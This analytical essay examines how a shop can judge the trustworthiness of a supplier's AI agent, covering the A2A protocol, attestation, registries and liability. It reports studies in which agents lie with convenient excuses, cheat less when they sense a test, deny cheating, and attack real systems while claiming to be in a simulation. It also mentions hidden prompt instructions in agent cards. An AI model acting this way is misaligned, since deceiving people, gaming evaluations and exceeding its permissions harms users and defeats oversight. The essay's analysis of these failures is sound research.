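An agent that tells the truth in one situation may not do so in another. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), language-model agents played six repeated games. In each round they planned privately, announced what they would do and then acted. A single model's rate of deviation ranged from 0% to 98.6%, depending on the game.

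A second version of Trilemma shows the same thing on a smaller scale. George, a colleague from outside the team, asks whether Alice is free at four o'clock. Bob then suggests four o'clock, his only free time, for the first meeting about the launch. If Alice's agent accepts George's request, it can tell Bob that she is busy, as if her meeting with George could not be moved. When the employee did not want to avoid Bob, agents usually offered to move the meeting with George.

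GPT-5.6 Sol used this excuse in eight of ten runs, although 11 of its 20 agents had deceived nobody in the main experiment. All 20 of Kimi K3's agents had deceived someone in the main experiment, but it used the excuse in at most two of ten runs. Taraz and colleagues note that the second version had the strictest confidentiality instruction, which may explain part of the change in GPT-5.6 Sol.

A shop learns little about whether a supplier's agent will use a convenient excuse for a late delivery from never having caught it claiming to have stock that doesn't exist. The shop needs some record of how the agent behaves when an excuse is available.

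### Records made during tests

There is a practical danger that an agent will recognise trial orders. In 96% of the episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report by the British government's AI Security Institute. The model did not necessarily believe that it was being evaluated or act on the possibility.

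Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used readings of a model's internal states to look for signs that treating a situation as a test affected its choices. In 43% of the company's audit records for Mythos 5.2, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let this shape an important choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

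A small experiment suggests that telling an agent it is being tested can greatly change its conduct. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two versions of Claude Fable a task that tempted them to cheat, then added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark for measuring behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 34% to 7% of attempts for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative.

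Suppose a supplier's agent cheated at the same rates as Fable 5.2, 7% of the time on orders it recognised as trials and 34% on real ones. It would have a 48% chance of completing ten trial orders without cheating, but only a 1.6% chance of completing ten real ones. A shop that assumed the agent behaved the same way on both would greatly overestimate its safety.

Models can also mistake the real world for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed.

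Anthropic at first accepted that the model had believed this. It later decided that the model's own statements did not justify such a strong claim. Its researchers had re-run the model from points during the incident with altered evidence. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

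*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between words and conduct in a simulation of a separate incident. The model frequently attacked people in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Answers about past conduct may be no more reliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five leading models the AI Security Institute tested on security tasks would not admit to cheating when asked.

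A shop can't correct for all this by lowering its trust in every trial record by the same amount. Fable 5.2 cheated less when it learned that someone was measuring its behaviour, whereas Mythos 5 did its worst damage while saying that nothing around it was real. An agent that suspects an order is a trial might therefore take extra care with it, or take less care because it believes no real shop needs the tents.

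### One name, several agents

Two versions of a model may behave very differently, even if a supplier uses both under one name. In a simulated exercise that Anthropic based on the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Mythos 5.1.

Newer models also behaved better in simulations of the institute's own incident, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Training may have improved the newer models, or they may have been more aware that someone was testing them. Only the first explanation gives users much reason to expect the same improvement outside a test.

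New instructions can change an agent's conduct as much as a new model can. In Trilemma, the same seven models disclosed the secret either 71% or 1% of the time, depending on what their instructions said about confidentiality. A supplier could easily change its agent's instructions, and a shop dealing with the agent would still see the same name and writing style.

If the agent may have changed, the shop should take a single failure more seriously. Suppose a supplier has delivered 95 of 100 orders, and the shop thinks there is a 10% chance that it has just installed a model that would deliver only 60%. The shop's forecast for the next order is

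0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.915.

If that order fails, the chance that the supplier has installed the worse model rises to

(0.1 × 0.40)/(0.1 × 0.40 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.47,

and the forecast for the following order falls to about 79%. The beta estimate, which assumes that nothing has changed, would fall only from 94% to 93%. But the shop has to get the figures of 10% and 60% from somewhere other than this supplier's record, such as its experience with other suppliers that have changed models.

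### The same mistake many times

Several suppliers may use copies of one model. This can help a shop judge a new supplier, because other copies with similar instructions already have a record. But the suppliers may also all make the same mistake.

In one incident that Anthropic investigated, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, whose name resembled that of the fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. But some copies of a model can misbehave when others do not. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

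Even a partial overlap in errors can make backup orders much less useful. Suppose a shop orders the same tents from four suppliers, each of which fails on 10% of orders. If their failures are unrelated, all four will fail together on 0.01% of orders. But suppose the suppliers all use the same model, and half of each one's failures come from orders that the model always misreads. All four would then fail together on about 5% of orders, which is 500 times as often. The shop would do better with two suppliers that used different models, provided their failures were unrelated, because those two would fail together on only 1% of orders.

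Copies of a model can also make a weak conclusion look well supported. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* points out that when agents repeat stories based on the same inference, the stories can seem to confirm one another. If a shop asks three copies of a model whether a supplier is sound, and they all read the same reviews, the second and third answers add little evidence to the first.

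### Looking inside as well

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can help when their behaviour has more than one possible explanation. For example, an agent that says Alice wants the review because she would like to learn something new may or may not be telling the truth. Taraz and colleagues labelled such a message from an open-weight model as misdirection only if the agent's earlier reasoning showed, openly or by implication, that the stated reason was not the real one.

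The agents' reasoning also makes it harder to say which false claims were lies. Of the 41 agents that made false claims, 20 had noted beforehand that the claim was false. Eighteen of these then argued the doubt away, and 12 ended up treating the claim as true. If lying means saying something you disbelieve at the time, those 12 may not have lied, though they misled their colleagues just as much.

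Someone with access to a model can experiment on it as well as read its reasoning. When Anthropic re-ran Mythos 5 from the same point with different evidence, it carried out what Moore called a multiple experiment. Unlike Moore's deterministic machines, a language model can give different answers to the same input, so researchers have to run each version of the experiment many times.

Re-running an agent from earlier points in a record can reveal luck that the record alone would hide. An internal Anthropic model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real. When researchers re-ran it from earlier points, it continued the attack in most cases, so its restraint may have been accidental. Direct examination of internal states gave only weak evidence that some of Mythos 5's statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it.

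Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening. Visible reasoning should therefore supplement a record of behaviour, not replace it.

Reading an agent's reasoning is most useful for questions that its record cannot answer. The supplier in the earlier example fails on one order in five and may put larger customers first. With a 10% chance that it follows such a rule, the forecast was 72% that it would fill a smaller shop's order on a day when a larger shop also orders. Suppose an auditor may read a sample of the supplier's reasoning. An agent with the rule would mention it in the sample 60% of the time, and an agent without the rule would write something similar 3% of the time.

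If the auditor finds a mention of the rule, the probability that the agent follows it rises to

(0.1 × 0.60)/(0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.03) ≈ 0.69,

and the forecast falls from 72% to about 25%, so the shop should probably order elsewhere that day. If the auditor finds nothing, the forecast rises only to about 76%.

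## What a system of opaque agents needs

A supplier may refuse to let a customer's auditor read its agent's reasoning, and Agent2Agent, the protocol in the tent prototype, does not require that access. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes "opaque execution" a guiding principle. Agents cooperate using the abilities they declare and the information they exchange, without sharing their memory, plans or tools.

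Google launched Agent2Agent, or A2A, in April 2025 and soon gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open software projects. The first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026 and is the latest release listed in the specification. According to Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), the protocol moved in August 2026 to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation also hosts. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) notes that the Agentic AI Foundation also oversees the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI applications to tools and data. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance* describes an eight-seat steering committee whose members include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce and SAP.

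The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* counts supporters, but supporting a protocol is easier than using it. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, found only five of 22 AI firms using A2A.

### The tent order in four steps

As Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, explains, the protocol standardises four things: an agent's card, the messages it exchanges, the task it works on and the artifact it produces. In an order for 100 tents, they give the shop the following:

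| Step | What the shop can establish | What the supplier only declares |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Which website it came from and, if the card has a valid signature, that nobody has altered it | The agent's skills and version |
| Message | That it has the right format and came from the server the shop contacted | What it intends, and whether the message is true |
| Task | Which status the supplier's agent has reported, and when | That work is under way or finished |
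| Artifact | The contents of the file | That the tents it describes have arrived |

The shop's agent first fetches the card from a standard location on the supplier's website. The card gives the name and version of the supplier's agent, the address for orders, the login requirements and a list of skills, such as "supply camping equipment". Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, which documents the format, calls a skill "largely a descriptive concept", and nobody has to test whether the agent has the skills listed.

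An attacker could copy the card and change only the address, so that orders go elsewhere. A signature protects against this, though the protocol makes signing optional. The supplier puts the card into a standard form, with its fields in a fixed order and no unnecessary spaces, and signs the result with a private key. The shop puts its copy into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed the address, the check fails.

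The Agentic AI Foundation describes signed cards as a way to verify identity. Ghumare makes a narrower claim: a signature protects the card's contents but doesn't establish whether the shop should deal with the organisation behind the key. The signature may include a link to the public key, so an impostor could sign a false card with its own key and link to that. To rule this out, the shop needs a list of trusted keys from another source. A signature also doesn't protect the shop from a hostile signer who has hidden instructions for the shop's language model in a skill description.

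Next, the shop's agent sends a message asking for 100 tents by Friday, either as text or as data with labelled fields. The supplier's server must check the sender's credentials. It can answer with a message or open a task.

If the supplier's "accept" is only a message, the shop should keep a copy. The A2A Protocol specification warns that messages are not a reliable way to deliver critical information, and lets the supplier's agent decide which ones to keep in the task's history.

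A task can be in any of nine states, none of which means "accepted". "Submitted" means that the agent has acknowledged the task, and "working" means that the agent is processing it. The agent can still change the status to "rejected" if it decides that it can't or won't continue. The shop can ask to cancel, but the protocol does not guarantee that the cancellation will succeed.

"Completed" means the task finished successfully, but the protocol doesn't specify what the task was. One supplier's agent might report completion when it has entered the order in its books, and another only when the tents have reached the shop. Neither side can reopen a completed task, so a shop still waiting for its tents has to start a new task to complain, though it can refer to the old one.

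The artifact is the task's output, perhaps an order confirmation or a delivery note. The shop still has to count the tents.

### What "accept" commits the supplier to

A2A does not determine what a supplier owes after its agent has answered "accept". *Communication Meaning* (Chopra and Christie, 2023) argues that this kind of gap is typical, and that research on networks and distributed systems has concentrated on delivering messages reliably and in order while neglecting what they mean to the programs that use them. The paper predates A2A, but its description fits the A2A specification, which requires agents to deliver updates in the order they were generated and has no rule about what the updates oblige anyone to do.

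They recommend "information protocols", invented by Munindar Singh, which specify what a sender must know before it can send each message. Their example is a purchase:

| Message | What the sender must already know | What the message adds |
|---|---|---|
| Request, from shop to supplier | Nothing | An order number and an item |
| Delivery, from supplier to shop | The order number and the item | A record of delivery |
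| Payment, from shop to supplier | The order number and the item | A record of payment |

The shop can pay before or after delivery, because neither message depends on the other. If the payment message arrives before the request, the supplier can still send the goods, since the payment message gives the order number and names the item. A service that delivered messages only in the order they were sent would hold the payment message until the request arrived.

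Chopra and Christie then add a commitment that refers to these messages. The shop's request creates it, delivery within a day makes it unconditional, and payment within a day discharges it. Each firm can tell from the messages it has sent and received whether the commitment is still in force. Under a similar rule, "accept" could create the supplier's commitment to deliver.

Chopra and Christie admit that three decades of work on software for multi-agent systems have had little broad impact. They also compare information protocols to assembly language, the low-level code in which programmers once wrote software, because complex protocols are hard to get right. They quote the internet pioneer David Clark on one reason systems researchers avoided the problem. The alternative to a standard delivery service, he said, was for each application's designer to build the desired behaviour, "and we don't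 know how to do that." Chopra and Christie answer that information protocols now provide a way to do it.

A defender of A2A could say that a general protocol should not define what acceptance means in every trade. A2A allows extensions, which are published additions that an agent lists on its card and can make compulsory. A client that does not declare support for a compulsory extension gets an error. Suppliers of camping equipment could publish an extension in which a "firm acceptance" commits the supplier to deliver a stated number of tents by a stated date or pay compensation.

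This is a reasonable division of labour, and it resembles Chopra and Singh's advice that designers publish what each message means in their line of business. But it helps only firms that adopt the same extension. Until the shop and the supplier both do, the shop's language model has to interpret "accept" as ordinary English. It may do that well, but its interpretation does not bind the supplier.

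### A firm that answers for the agent

The shop can complain or sue only if it knows which firm is responsible for the agent. To establish this, an independent body can check that the supplier is a registered company and certify its key. The company then signs a credential for its agent with that key, including limits such as "may sell goods worth up to $10,000". In 2025 Tobin South and colleagues proposed credentials that link an agent to the person who authorised it, based on existing standards for website logins.

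Such a credential gives reason to expect that somebody will be there to answer a complaint, though it gives little evidence about whether the tents will arrive. It also makes a record more useful, because a firm cannot abandon its registered name as easily as an agent can change its address.

The checks cost money, which burdens a small supplier more than a large one. The credential also depends on the key staying secret. Raza, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) warn in *TRiSM for Agentic AI* that an attacker could steal an agent's key and issue commands in its name. A fraudster could even pass every check without lying, by registering a company that owns nothing.

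Identity is harder to establish when an order passes through several agents. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* reports that Eon, a cloud data company, found that A2A did not carry the identity of the person asking a question, or enough information about an answer's sources for a second person to check it. Even so, Eon would choose A2A again. In the tent order, a factory's agent might know that the supplier's agent had contacted it, but not which shop wanted the tents or whether the shop had approved the purchase.

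A2A lets an agent pause a task and ask for authorisation. Each agent in a chain can pass the request back until it reaches someone who can approve it, such as the person at the shop who approves large payments. Ghumare stresses that pausing the task does not itself authorise anything. He also warns that if the approval returns as a credential through the same chain, every agent in the chain may be able to read it.

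### A record that others can check

According to Ghumare, A2A doesn't even have a standard registry of which agents exist. A client can look for an agent's card on a supplier's website or in a catalogue, but it has to choose which catalogue to use. A registry of past conduct would need more than a list of cards, and the ratings on ERC-8004, the blockchain registry for AI agents, show how easily people can use false identities to fill such a registry with praise.

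A better registry might record orders instead of opinions. The supplier and the shop could both sign a short entry when they agree on an order, and again when the tents arrive. Other shops could then base their forecasts on real deals, and the supplier would have a reason to protect its record.

Making the first entry before anyone knows the outcome makes failures harder to hide. Suppose a supplier delivers 80 of its 100 orders. If it could register deals afterwards and leave out half of its failures, its record would be 80 out of 90, or 89%. If it has to register every order at the start, those ten failures still appear as orders never marked as delivered. A cautious shop could count them as failures and arrive at the correct rate of 80%.

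The supplier could still fill the registry with invented orders from companies it controls. When a real shop refuses to sign for a delivery, someone also has to find out whether the tents failed to arrive or the shop wants to avoid paying. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, because competitors could see from a public list of orders which shops buy from which suppliers, and how often. The registry could publish only totals, but then its users would have to trust whoever added them up.

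### Which model is running

A record is a poor guide if the supplier has since replaced the model behind its agent. The version number on an A2A card doesn't prove that the model is the same, because the supplier writes it. Remote attestation provides better evidence. When a server starts a program, a protected chip computes a short fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key that the chip's maker has certified. The shop compares this fingerprint with the one it saw before. Even if only one number in the model has changed, the fingerprints will differ.

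In the earlier example, the supplier might have just installed a worse model, so the shop's forecast was 91.5%. If attestation rules out a new model, the forecast rises to 95%.

The supplier has to run its agent on suitable hardware and tell customers about every update. If it rents its language model from another company, its own chip can attest only to the program that queries the model, so the company that runs the model would have to provide an attestation too. A supplier might also show the shop an attested program but use a different one to answer the shop's orders. To prevent this, the attested program can sign each reply with a key that no other program has.

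The main weakness is that the same model can behave very differently under different instructions, as the models in Trilemma did. The supplier could include its instructions in the fingerprint, so that the shop could see when they had changed without seeing the instructions themselves. But an agent's instructions may contain the day's prices and stock, so the fingerprint would change every day unless the supplier kept its fixed policies separate. Burgess argues that the effective design of such agents changes even from one request to the next, as they combine different tools and services. Even with a perfect attestation, the shop would know which program is running but would still have to work out what it will do.

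### Who pays when the tents do not come

Liability rules let the shop rely on compensation when it cannot be sure of delivery. The simplest rule makes a firm responsible for whatever its agent agrees to. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law took roughly this approach in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that countries can adopt. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the Model Law attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to carry them out, even if the result was unexpected.

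It makes an exception for some surprises. Suppose the supplier's agent misplaces a decimal point and accepts $90 for tents worth $9,000. The shop cannot rely on that acceptance if the supplier could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or should have known, that it was a mistake. This prevents a shop from searching for faulty agents to exploit, but a supplier that regrets a deal can also try to use the exception as an excuse to get out of it.

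Burgess suggests that when nobody can practically trace a decision to a person, responsibility could extend to the agent itself. He imagines people treating agents first as artefacts, then as minors and only later as responsible individuals. Holding the agent responsible would be worse for the shop than suing the supplier, because an agent owns nothing and could not pay for the tents unless someone had set money aside for it. A firm would also have less reason to test its agent if it could shift the blame to the agent.

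Strict liability raises costs for honest firms, which will buy insurance or limit what their agents may agree to, and will pass some of the cost on in their prices. Its greatest weakness is enforcement, because a small claim can cost more to pursue than it is likely to recover. Suppose a shop has an 80% chance of winning its case and would spend $3,000 on it, win or lose. On average, it would gain $4,200 by suing over a $9,000 order but lose $2,280 by suing over a $900 one. A supplier that cheats only on small orders therefore has little to fear from the courts.

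The shop also has to prove what the supplier's agent said. Encryption protects a message in transit but does not give the shop a copy that a court can check. An A2A card has a field for a signature, but Google Cloud's documentation shows no such field in the ordinary message format. Firms that expect disputes should therefore use an extension that signs acceptances, or have a third party keep a log.

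### How much to disclose

All of these arrangements require the supplier to reveal something. Revealing more helps the shop predict the supplier's conduct, but it also lets competitors and attackers learn more. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* presents opacity as a benefit because it protects private data and intellectual property. The buying agent's secret price limit in the tent prototype is an example of such data. Competitors might also refuse to join a system that exposed their methods to one another.

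Disclosing an agent's reasoning can make that reasoning worse evidence about the agent. If a supplier knows that customers will read it, the supplier has an incentive to train the agent to write reasoning they will like. The text may then reveal less about the agent than it did when only the supplier could read it.

The shop may not need the information anyway. Take the supplier that might put larger customers first, on a day when a larger shop is also ordering. Without an audit, the shop put the chance of delivery at 72%. If a missed delivery would cost it $1,000, its expected loss is $280, so it should pay $250 for a backup order. An audit of the agent's reasoning would find a mention of the rule about 9% of the time, and the shop would still buy the backup. If the audit found no mention, the shop would raise its estimate to about 76% and do slightly better without the backup, at an expected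 loss of about $235. On average, the audit would save the shop about $14. If the backup cost only $200, the audit would be worth nothing, because the shop would buy the backup whatever the audit found.

A supplier that would lose more than $14 by opening its records therefore has good reason to refuse this shop. But the same audit could serve many customers. Twenty shops like this one would together gain about $270, though each would prefer the others to pay for the audit. This is one argument for requiring disclosure, or for having a marketplace commission the audit and charge all its members.

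The case for compulsory disclosure is stronger when secrecy harms people who have no say in the deal. If an agent breaks into a company's systems, that company never had the chance to ask for an audit. Shops that place backup orders have a related problem. Two suppliers that use the same model may fail together, but neither has much reason to find out which model its rival uses. Unless both suppliers disclose their models, the shop may pay for a backup that fails on the same day as the original order.

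The supplier does not have to reveal everything to everyone. A2A already lets an agent show a more detailed card to clients that have logged in, and vary the details for each client. An auditor could read an agent's instructions and tell customers only whether those instructions favour large orders. A marketplace could collect the names of its suppliers' models and warn a shop when its main and backup suppliers use the same model, without publishing the list.

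These intermediaries would see much private information, and the shop would have to rely on their reports. Still, the case for requiring disclosure is much stronger for some facts than for others. A supplier loses little by naming the firm responsible for its agent or announcing that it has changed the model, and a shop cannot reliably learn either fact from delivery records. Revealing price limits would hurt the supplier and do little to help the shop predict whether the tents will arrive. An agent's reasoning falls between these two cases. A supplier might reasonably keep it private during ordinary trade but preserve it for a court or an investigator to read after a serious failure.
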